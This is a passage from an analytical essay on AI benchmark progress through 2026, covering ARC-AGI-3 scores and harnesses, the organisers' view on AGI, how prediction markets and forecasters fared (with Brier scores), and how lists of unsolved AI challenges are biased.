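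The table shows how official scores changed over the year. The scores with the provider's settings come from ARC Prize, and most of the later Standard scores come from Faisal.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | With the provider's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
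| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW made the same comparison and gives the proper one as 62.7% against 7.8%. That is still an eightfold increase in less than two months, so the model had improved a great deal regardless of the adapter.

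Memory made more difference to Astra than reasoning time did. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% using the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at the highest reasoning setting with the Standard harness. Which company leads also depends on the harness. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 was ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with the Standard harness and slightly behind it with the providers' settings.

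Astra kept notes on the state of a game in a shorthand it invented as it played, close to algebra or code. For a game with adjustable bars, one plan was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 identify bars by colour. Other notes recorded which spot on the grid operated which control. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise and compact.

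In a separate experiment, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another for moving patrols, and a script that checked its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize credits those results jointly to the model and its tools, because the human testers had no tools.

With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The organisers had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even once they could win. They now report that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it has learned how a game works.

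Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if that covers one pass through the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, or roughly $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed. On that assumption, Astra cost around 20 times as much per game as a successful tester. The Standard harness cost more, at $26,098, and scored lower.

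The cost of solving the public games fell quickly in the autumn. Lehmann and colleagues paid about $2,986 for Claude Opus 5 to score 100% on them. Less than four months later, GPT-6.2 Sol matched that score for about $31. That was $1.24 per game, far less than ARC Prize had paid a person per attempt. However, the public games are easier, and Tycho's designers knew them.

Efficiency also improved in the offline contest. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3, after a round that ended on 30 June, with a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. Faisal reports that the same team won in December with 72.56%. Frieder's entry reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard with a single graphics card. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files that the model can reread when its working memory fills up, and it doesn't train the model's weights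 on the test games. No one has claimed the grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 yet.

### What the organisers conclude about general intelligence

Under the launch paper's standard, an AI system would beat ARC-AGI-3 by matching human efficiency, averaged across all the private games, when seeing each for the first time. Astra, run with its provider's settings, did this on the semi-private games. ARC Prize reserves the fully private games for the contest and a few partners, and companies' models don't play them, so Astra has not strictly met the standard. ARC Prize nevertheless writes that Astra "clears this bar" and has passed human parity by the test's measure of efficiency.

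The organisers call this meaningful progress towards generalisation but decline to call Astra artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize notes that the games are small, have fixed goals and always respond to an action in the same way, unlike most of the real world. It also believes a future AGI should be able to solve them with the Standard harness, with which no model has yet scored above 81.2%.

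They held this position before they saw Astra's score, having warned at the launch that saturating the test would not prove AGI. Their paper describes the gap they want to measure as "definitionally a moving target", which requires a new test whenever machines catch up. Chollet's criterion for AGI is that nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. A model could therefore pass every existing ARC test and still fail the criterion if someone devised one new set of such tasks.

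Other researchers have found gaps in what the games test. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which recorded people thinking aloud as they played, notes that a player can often work out a rule from a visible change next to the action. It also finds that everyday expectations let players predict some mechanisms without much exploring. It recommends games with hidden states, delayed effects, chance events and physics that contradicts experience. Lehmann and colleagues add that a successful run doesn't show how much a model learned during the game and how much it knew beforehand. Chollet's definition of intelligence depends on that distinction.

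ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

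## What forecasters and markets expected of the ARC tests

Chollet rarely put probabilities on his expectations of machines, but several hundred amateur forecasters did, mostly on three websites. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open collect probabilities from volunteers and combine them. On Manifold, people bet play money on whether something will happen, and the price of a bet serves as the probability. Afterwards, whoever runs a question "resolves" it by applying its written rules. For several ARC questions, those rules affected the outcome as much as the scores did.

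### One o3 result, three resolutions

Many of the questions used a threshold of 85%, the score that ARC Prize required for its grand prize. In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, Mitchell quotes the organisers' explanation that 85% was "high enough to consider ARC-AGI as solved" but low enough to allow for flaws in the test.

Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* (2024) opened in July 2024 and had only four forecasters. Their combined forecast gave a 25% chance of success by June 2025, 50% by July 2026 and 75% by March 2028. Metaculus resolved the question to 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 87.5%. The forecasters had therefore given less than a 25% chance of success by that date. Treated as a yes-or-no forecast, this would have a Brier score of at least 0.56.

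The organisers don't seem to have expected such a jump either. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published two days before the announcement, reported a best score of 53.6% on the same 100 semi-private puzzles, under a banner that read "New ideas still needed."

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, ran a similar question on Manifold, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*. It allowed commercial models but limited the running cost to roughly $10,000, in line with ARC Prize's own rule. o3 passed 85% on the public puzzles only at its more expensive setting, which exceeded that limit, so the 2024 part of the question resolved to no. Greenblatt had warned in the rules that it was unclear how to treat a private model with no known price, and o3 was such a model.

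A 10% forecast of "85% by the end of 2024" would have received a Brier score of 0.81 under the Metaculus rules, which counted the result as a yes, and 0.01 under Greenblatt's, which counted it as a no. The same result did not resolve a third question, Metaculus' *When will an AI system achieve a score of at least 85%* (2024). That question was still open in November 2025, with 19 forecasters and an estimate of June 2026.

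### A prize that o3 could not win

On 16 December 2024, four days before the o3 announcement, Manifold's market *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* stood at 49%, with 202 traders. The prize was for an open program that could run within the contest's computing limits, so a commercial model such as o3 couldn't enter. Manifold later listed the same market at 12% and at 7%.

Under the market's rules, the bar would stay at 85% on the private set if the organisers changed the requirements in 2025. This covered a higher threshold but not a new set of puzzles, which the organisers introduced for the 2025 contest. Solving the old puzzles no longer won anything, and nobody claimed the prize. The 49% forecast has a Brier score of 0.24, about the same as a coin flip.

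### Predicting the winning score

Good Judgment Open asked its volunteers to forecast the winning score in each of the first two ARC Prize contests. In Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2024), the final forecast from 45 people gave a 94% chance of a score between 55% and 70%, and a 2% chance of one between 40% and 55%. ARC Prize (2024) reported a best score of 55.5%, just inside the favoured range. But the prize required teams to publish their code, and the team with the best score had not, so the winning entry was one that scored 53.5%.

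To score this forecast by hand, one can turn the ranges into four yes-or-no questions:

| Will the winner score at least... | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%? | 100% | Yes | 0.00 |
| 55%? | 98% | No | 0.96 |
| 70%? | 4% | No | 0.00 |
| 85%? | 1% | No | 0.00 |

The average is 0.24, worse than the 0.15 that someone who knew nothing would have scored by giving each of the five ranges a 20% chance. If the team with 55.5% had been eligible, the volunteers' forecast would have scored 0.0005, which is nearly perfect. The volunteers probably knew the leaderboard well but either overlooked the rule about publishing code or assumed that the team would comply.

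Forecasters did much better a year later. In Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025), 17 people gave a 54% chance to a score between 20% and 30%, and the winner scored 24%. Their forecast scored 0.02 by the same method, compared with 0.10 for a forecast that spread the probability evenly over the eight ranges.

The 2025 question also excluded the scores of disqualified models. A companion question, Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize*, made an exception for models disqualified only because their makers declined the licensing obligations. If the events of 2024 had recurred, the two questions could have treated different teams as the best.

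Manifold's traders expected more from the 2025 contest. At one point, the 29 traders in the market *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* expected a winning score of 41.5% on average and saw only a 27% chance that it would be below 30%.

In Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025), 124 people forecast what the top score on the public leaderboard would be on 31 August. Their median forecast was 24%. The winner's final score was also 24%, but it came from different puzzles more than two months later, so it doesn't show whether the forecast was right.

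### A contest score and a commercial score

Manifold's question *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* resolved to no on 5 December 2025, because the contest winner had scored 24%. The same month, Poetiq's commercial system reached 54% on ARC-AGI-2, so the answer would have been yes if the question had covered all AI systems.

Some of the 78 traders had noticed the ambiguity, and one asked whether the market was about the contest entry or about whether any AI lab could get 50% under any conditions. The rules pointed to the contest's Top Score Prize, which went only to open programs that cost about $50 to run. But traders kept bringing up new commercial models in the comments, until one asked what those had to do with the market.

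In February 2026, Manifold's market *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, which covered commercial models, gave a 48% chance of this happening before April. An automated trader argued that the probability should be about 5%, since the best score was 54% and a 36-point jump in six weeks would be the largest in the test's history. Another trader called this "outdated analysis". By then, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%, five or six points short of the threshold.

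The bot was apparently right, since the best score ARC Prize lists for June is still 89.2%. Its 5% probability would get a very good Brier score, even though the bot had both the starting point and the gap wrong.

### The 2026 grand prize

By June 2026, 83 people had traded on Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?*, and the market probability was 45%. Yi-Chia Chen won the contest in December with a score above 85%, so the prize was claimed in time and the forecast's Brier score was 0.30.

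In the spring another automated trader had put the chance at 12%, which scores 0.77. Its stated reasons were that an open system would have to gain 61 points in eight months, and that the release of ARC-AGI-3 implied the organisers expected the old prize to remain unclaimed. It also gave the best commercial score as about 77%, although Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% more than two months earlier.

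The bot and the market's traders may have been forecasting the wrong event. ARC Prize promised to give the 2026 grand prize to the top entry whatever it scored. Under the market's rules, if the organisers changed the threshold, the first "public, binding commitment to pay out" would be enough for a yes. Once the promise was public, the gap between the top score and the threshold hardly mattered, and a trader who read both the prize rules and the market rules could reasonably have estimated a probability far above 45%.

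### Forecasts for ARC-AGI-3

Three Manifold markets opened soon after the launch of ARC-AGI-3, when the best model scored 0.5%. In the second quarter of 2026, the 26 traders in Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* gave a 15% chance of this happening before July, 52% before January 2027 and 81% before July 2027. GPT-6 Astra passed 50% in September. The first two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.02 and 0.23.

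In April, ARC Prize had changed the scoring when it released the data in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. It replaced the second-best player on each level with the median player as the human baseline, and increased the maximum score a model could earn on a level from 100% to 115%. These changes raised scores by about half a point. The market's creator was "pretty annoyed" because people had traded under the old rules. However, the creator couldn't apply those rules, since ARC Prize doesn't publish detailed results for its private games.

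In Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, OpenAI had a 32% chance, Anthropic 26% and Google 23%. Its 22 traders disagreed about whether a model in a special harness should count. Astra scored 62.7% with the plain Standard harness and would have passed 50% under any of the proposed rules, so the dispute didn't matter in either market.

A third market did depend on such details. Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* stood at 16% in May, after 75 people had traded, and one trader had called the chance "<1%". The outcome depends on two choices:

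- **The baseline.** If "human" means a score of 100%, Astra narrowly missed it with 99.9%, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached it in November. If it means the average tester, whom OpenAI estimated at 48%, Astra passed with either harness.
- **The harness.** Both of those near-perfect scores used the model provider's own settings for managing memory. With the Standard harness, no model has scored above 81.2%.

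The rules left the evaluation to the test's creators, who publish both kinds of result and write that Astra has passed human parity in its use of actions. That favours a yes. The 16% forecast would score 0.71 if the answer is yes and 0.03 if it is no.

A person can beat the baseline overall and still score below 100%. One trader played a game in 469 actions, against a baseline total of 577, but scored only 76.6% under the original rules because of a couple of slow levels. Published scores can also differ slightly. TNW noticed that Chollet had given Astra's Standard result as 66% in a post, while the official table has 62.7%. A market with a threshold of 65% would have been hard to resolve, because the two figures fall on either side of it.

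### Scores and their limits

The table lists the forecasts in date order. For questions with ranges, the Brier score is the average over the thresholds, as in the worked example.

| Date of forecast | Source | People | Event | Forecast | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | Metaculus | 4 | 85% on ARC | Median July 2026 | December 2024 | – |
| November 2024 | Good Judgment Open | 45 | Winning score, 2024 contest | 94% on 55–70% | 53.5% | 0.24 |
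| December 2024 | Manifold | 202 | Original grand prize claimed by end of 2025 | 49% | No | 0.24 |
| 2025 | Manifold | 29 | Winning score, 2025 contest | 23% on 20–30% | 24% | 0.09 |
| November 2025 | Good Judgment Open | 17 | Winning score, 2025 contest | 54% on 20–30% | 24% | 0.02 |
| November 2025 | Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2026?* | 78 | Grand prize claimed in 2025 | 9% | No | 0.01 |
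| February to March 2026 | Manifold | 63 | 90% on ARC-AGI-2 before April | 18% | Apparently no | 0.03 |
| April to June 2026 | Manifold | 26 | 50% on ARC-AGI-3 before 2027 | 52% | Yes | 0.23 |
| May 2026 | Manifold | 75 | Human score on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 | 16% | Depends on the rules | 0.71 or 0.03 |
| June 2026 | Manifold | 83 | Grand prize claimed before 2027 | 45% | Yes | 0.30 |

An average of the last column would be almost useless as a measure of forecasting skill. Three of the forecasts are within five points of 50%, so they would have scored between 0.20 and 0.30 whatever happened. The 0.01 for the 2025 grand prize did not take much skill either, because the contest had ended or was about to end by the time of the forecast.

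The rows are also far from independent. Four depend mostly on the 2025 contest, and two more on Astra's release. Chen's win also settled markets that are not in the table, including Manifold's *In what year will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed?*, where six traders had put 40% on 2025–2026, and *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before 2030?*, which stood at 81%. Including those two would not add another event. Some of the same people also argue in the comments on both the 2025 contest and ARC-AGI-3, so if they share a mistaken view of AI progress, it will affect several prices.

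A market's score also depends on when its price is taken. The market on the original grand prize scores 0.24 at its December 2024 price of 49%, but 0.01 at its later price of 12%. A fair comparison would use each market's price at the same length of time before its deadline, or its average price over its whole life.

There are perhaps six separate results, too few to tell whether these forecasters were well calibrated, but they suggest the direction of the errors. In 2024 and 2025 forecasters tended to expect too much of the offline contest and, on thinner evidence, too little of commercial models. By 2026 they were underestimating both. This is consistent with people following one headline number for "AI on ARC" when the contest and commercial models had separate scores that moved at different times.

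### Chollet's predictions

Chollet's best-known forecast from 2024, that a language model probably wouldn't reach 80% within a year, was proved wrong after six months. Forecasters on Metaculus also expected slow progress, and their median forecast for reaching 85% was two years away.

Chollet's forecast for the next test, ARC-AGI-2, was more accurate. When he announced o3's results in December 2024, he wrote that the new test could reduce its score to under 30%, even with the larger amount of computation. The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored about 3% at its medium setting, and The Decoder, in an article on Chollet's views, put it at 1% to 2%. The released version was weaker than the one he had tested, but its score was far below 30%. He had an advantage over outside forecasters, since he was designing the test and had seen early results.

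In February 2026, he expected models to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year" and warned that scores would rise quickly if the big labs targeted it directly. In September, after Astra's result, he recalled giving the same estimate at the test's launch and wrote that progress had been "about 2x faster than I anticipated". Commenters quote both posts in a Hacker News discussion started by intenex.

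That concession is generous, because Chollet could have said that his original forecast was still open. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is dated 25 March, so his year runs until March 2027. Astra reached 99.9% in a little over five months, but only with its provider's settings. Chollet had also been bolder than the traders, who in the spring saw only about an even chance of a model reaching 50% by the end of the year.

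He also brought his AGI forecast forward. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese news report, describes the change but gives neither the old date nor the new one. The revision shows that the evidence surprised him, but no one can score the forecast until there is a date to check and some agreement about what would count as AGI.

Another of Chollet's claims can't be scored. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) revived his remark that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Nobody can observe how fast progress would have been if the industry had not concentrated on large language models. The remark doesn't strictly conflict with his shortened timeline, because progress could be faster than he expected and still slower than it might have been. But it has become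 harder to believe as language models have passed one of his tests after another.

ARC Prize, which organises ARC-AGI-3, has acknowledged that it was wrong to expect machines to need far more actions than people even on games they could win. Astra disproved this, though brute-force programs still waste actions, as expected. ARC Prize published the prediction only in hindsight, but the scoring formula's steep penalty for extra actions suggests that it did believe it.

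### The optimists

People who expected fast progress often predicted the models' abilities correctly but misjudged the event they bet on. In the comments on the original grand prize, one forecaster expected a score of 85% when the best entries were at about 30%. The forecaster reasoned that the puzzles seemed easy, that companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and that beating the test would bring status, but admitted that this was "Vibes based for the most part". The reasoning fits o3 rather well, but o3 couldn't win the prize, so a bet that its success would lead to a prize win would have lost.

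About a week after ARC Prize announced its 2024 contest, Greenblatt reported a score of 51% with GPT-4o, which by Mitchell's account shocked many people working on ARC. The same model got 5% when it answered directly. The two scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the comparison is inexact, but it was an early sign that existing models could do far more with extra computation at test time. Greenblatt's result supported what the scaling advocates had told Patel, that the missing part would be fairly easy to add.

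Some optimists expected progress on ARC-AGI-2 too soon. One trader recalled that a related market had risen above 50% in anticipation of GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. "Then gpt5 underperformed and i got owned", the trader wrote. Commercial systems scored above 50% on the benchmark four months after GPT-5's release.

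## How these forecasts compare with others, and which challenges get counted

The ARC forecasts provide a small amount of evidence on whether people usually underestimate AI. A 2025 survey, a 2022 tournament and a public bet add to it. They also help test one explanation for the errors, which is that forecasters may do well when a score is already moving but badly when it is near zero, because they then have no trend to extend.

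### Five benchmarks in 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the best AI scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the 421 respondents' median forecasts with what happened:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
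| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code a system starts with and 1 is that of an expert's solution.)

These are good forecasts. A forecast of no change would have missed by 26 to 48 points on the four percentage tests, while the median forecast missed by at most 20. Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and an average of 81% of these ranges did so across the five benchmarks. That figure is weaker evidence of calibration than it seems, because everyone was forecasting the same five numbers.

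Half the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every job by 2030. Those who expected this later forecast the benchmark results slightly more accurately, though the difference could easily be due to chance. There is therefore little sign that the respondents looked accurate only because they expected fast progress and 2025 was a fast year.

Part of the large error on Cybench came from an outdated starting score. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) explain in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they told respondents the best score was 35% because they did not know that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had added the same 27 points to 45%, they would have forecast 72%, which would have halved the error. Many respondents also expected companies not to publish high scores on a hacking test.

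The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect only because two groups of forecasters erred in opposite directions. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open and reported a score of 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast before the announcement was about 30 points too low, which puts it at roughly 10%. o3's reported score in 2024 was therefore already above that group's median forecast for the end of 2025. The median after the announcement was about 10 points too high. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters before o3 and 275 after it. If the survey had closed in mid-December, FrontierMath would have been its least accurate forecast.

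### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were "superforecasters", who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to resolve. On four AI questions, the participants had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

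| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Scored as a yes-or-no forecast, the last row has a Brier score of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. An earlier contest had similar results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that Jacob Steinhardt collected benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023, and that results on MATH and similar tests fell in the far tail of the forecasts. By the second year, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

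Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The institute's explanation is that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, though AI benchmarks were an exception.

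### A bet about a fox wearing lipstick

In June 2022 the best image generators drew the right objects but combined them wrongly. Scott Alexander, who later graded the 2016 survey's milestones, expected such problems "to go away with a few months of future research". A reader called Vitor replied that a true solution seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence. They bet $100, on terms set out in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*:

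- On 1 June 2025, the best available image generator would get five requests and produce ten images for each.
- Alexander would win if it got at least three requests right, with at least one image "correct in every particular".
- The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

One request was for an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut.

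Three months later, Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* claimed that Google's Imagen had got three of the five requests right. Imagen was restricted from drawing people, so the pictures showed robots instead. Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI had its professional graders judge the images. They accepted only one, saying that the llama had no clear bell on its tail and that the farmer's basketball was closer to orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim, and the bet continued.

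| Date | Model | Requests judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (Alexander), 1 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (Surge AI) |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 (Alexander), and Gwern agreed he had won |

Even the late-2024 images divided people, since *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* credits that model with four.

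Outside forecasters were too optimistic about the date. On the Metaculus question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 people put the chance of a win at 90%. Prediction-market users put it at 62%. DALL-E 3 fell one request short of winning, so the Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.38. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen, who oversaw the grading at Surge AI, was still confident that the bet would be won by 2025.

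Alexander won the bet, but he originally predicted "few months", and it took more than two years by all of these counts except his own first one. Vitor's prediction did worse, since nobody thinks GPT-4o has general human intelligence. Vitor could answer that five short requests don't amount to "truly solving" the problem. Gary Marcus, who devised the 1998 binary-number test, makes a similar argument in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He grants that Alexander won on the specifics but rejects the suggestion that AI has mastered composition.

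GPT-4o failed a harder request of Alexander's, for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. By April 2026, ChatGPT Images 2.0 had produced a picture of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle (Willison, 2026). One picture that someone chose to share is weak evidence, but it suggests that GPT-4o's failure may be out of date.

### Whether forecasters need a trend

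FrontierMath provides the best support for the hypothesis. The question and the outcome were the same for everyone, and the median error fell from about 30 points to about 10 once the best score had risen from 2% to 24%. The Olympiad result also fits. A gold medal is either won or not, with no percentage that rises each year, and forecasters gave it the lowest probabilities of the four AI outcomes in the tournament.

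Several other results don't fit:

- **Cybench** was well above zero, yet the median was 20 points too low. The stale starting score explains only half of that.
- **MMLU and QuALITY** offer four possible answers per question, so even a guesser gets 25%, and models were already doing better than that in 2022. Forecasters still expected too little.
- **Company revenue** had an obvious trend. AI Digest's respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8 times.
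- **The image bet** had visible progress by late 2022, after which forecasters expected too much.

People don't always expect too little progress when current figures are near zero. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. When the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.5%, traders gave roughly even odds that a model would score 50% by the end of 2026, and one did.

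So the hypothesis is at best half right. Forecasts that start near zero can miss by a lot in either direction, and a trend helps only while progress continues at the same speed. Even the FrontierMath comparison doesn't really show the effect of a trend, because two scores a month apart, 2% and 24%, hardly make one. A forecaster who extended that line would have predicted a perfect score by the spring. Respondents probably took o3's result as proof that a model could solve a good share of the problems. That explanation also needs more testing, because different people answered before and after the announcement, and this is a single question.

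When every model scores 2% on a new test, those scores are very little help in predicting how long the test will stay hard for models.

### How challenges get onto the list

Estimating how often AI solves "AI can't do this" challenges requires a list of them. A list made from memory will be biased, and not always in the same direction.

Success on a challenge makes news, as when o3 passed 85% on ARC and people who had never tried an ARC puzzle heard about it. There is no announcement when researchers leave a test unfinished, as they did with Omniglot. If we forget such cases, we will think challenges are solved more often than they are.

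The way people design tests creates the opposite bias. A designer who wants a hard test tries ideas on current models and keeps the ones the models fail. Tasks the models can already do never become famous challenges, so those successes go uncounted. Models have also had the least time to solve the newest tests. A list of the tests people are discussing this month will therefore consist mostly of failures, however fast models are improving.

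Choosing tasks for their low scores also affects how long tests seem to last. Some of those scores will come from a fixable detail and may disappear with the next model or setting. For example, the ARC-AGI-3 harness deleted a model's reasoning after every move. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026) reports that tests meant to stay hard for years are now saturated within months. That is fair for prominent tests, but it may not hold for tests that companies don't want to advertise.

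### Visual tasks that are easy for children

BabyVision looked like a good candidate for a lasting challenge when it came out in early 2026. Its 388 tasks need almost no knowledge. They involve following a line through a tangle, finding the odd pattern in a grid, matching a shape to its shadow or counting the blocks in a stack. *BabyVision* reports an average of 94.1% for adults and 49.7% for the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

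The researchers also tested 80 children on a smaller version. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, most of the leading models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini trailed six-year-olds by about 20 points. The researchers blamed a "verbalization bottleneck", in which the models turn a picture into something like a description before they reason about it and lose details such as the exact curve of an edge. They suggested models that keep a visual representation throughout.

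By July, BabyVision scores were much higher. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists 90.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Opus line rose from 14.2% with version 4.5 to 81.2% with version 4.8. The July models could run Python, which lets a model measure an image instead of describing it, so their scores aren't strictly comparable with the launch scores. For the same reason, the new scores don't refute the bottleneck explanation, though they do show that companies had a way around it within months. Fable 5 was 3.6 points below the adult average, and stronger models have come out since, so the launch results are no longer good grounds for citing BabyVision as an open challenge.

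ZeroBench, a set of visual questions chosen because the models of early 2025 failed them, has lasted better. In the same July table, the best models solved 23% of the questions without Python and 46% with it, even though a question counted as solved if any of five attempts was right.

The BabyVision paper also includes 280 tasks that a model has to answer by drawing, such as tracing the route through a maze. At launch, the best image generator scored 18.3%, and none of those tested solved any of the mazes. Those results predate ChatGPT Images 2.0, so they are a poor guide to what generators can do now.

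### The count with three more cases

Someone in December 2026 might list six challenges from memory: Bongard's original problems, SCAN, the three ARC tests and the image bet. If a challenge counts as solved when a system has matched the average person or met the target that its designers or judges set, the resolution rate is 100%, though some of the six were solved with help from prompts or the provider's own settings.

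The list left out three challenges: the full set of five Omniglot tasks, ZeroBench and BabyVision. No single system is known to have done all five Omniglot tasks at a human level, and ZeroBench was less than half solved in July. BabyVision could be counted as either solved or unsolved.

| List | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Six remembered challenges | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| With the three omitted cases, BabyVision still open | 6 of 9 | 67% |
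| With the three omitted cases, BabyVision solved | 7 of 9 | 78% |

The three ARC tests come from the same organisers and resemble one another. If they count as one challenge, the middle row becomes 4 of 7, or 57%.

A sceptic could have made the opposite mistake by counting only the challenges that AI was still failing. In March 2026 that list might have been ARC-AGI-3, BabyVision and ZeroBench, and the share solved would have been 0%. Adding SCAN, the first ARC test and the image bet, all of which had been solved, would have raised it to 50%.

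These percentages also ignore how long each challenge had been open. I exclude Bongard's problems here because for decades no machine could attempt them in their original form. The other five remembered challenges were open for a total of about 15 years before they were solved, a rate of one success every three years. The three omitted cases add nearly 14 years and at most one success, which lowers the rate to one every five or six years. Omniglot accounts for 11 of the added years, during which hardly anyone tried all five of its tasks.

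## Claims about fundamental limits made in 2025 and 2026

As models passed the older tests, researchers kept proposing new limits. Five claims from 2025 and 2026 concern pretraining, visual reasoning, long chains of reasoning, learning on the job and knowledge of the physical world. Each started from something AI systems did badly at the time. Researchers disagree about what causes these weaknesses, and therefore about how long they will last.

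### Chollet on pretraining

In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, the summary of a workshop talk he gave in December 2025, Chollet (2025) wrote, "Large-scale pretraining has plateaued on true generalization." Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Chollet named the ARC tests as a way to measure the missing abilities, such as inferring rules and learning new skills efficiently.

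The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path* reports the evidence Chollet had given earlier that year. GPT-4.5 was far larger than earlier models but scored only about 10% on the first ARC test and 0% on the second.

The claim is about one stage of training, so the high ARC scores of 2026 don't refute it. Even mvakde, who thinks ARC Prize underrates plain deep learning, attributes the gains on ARC-AGI-2 to later training and says that base models still score in the single digits.

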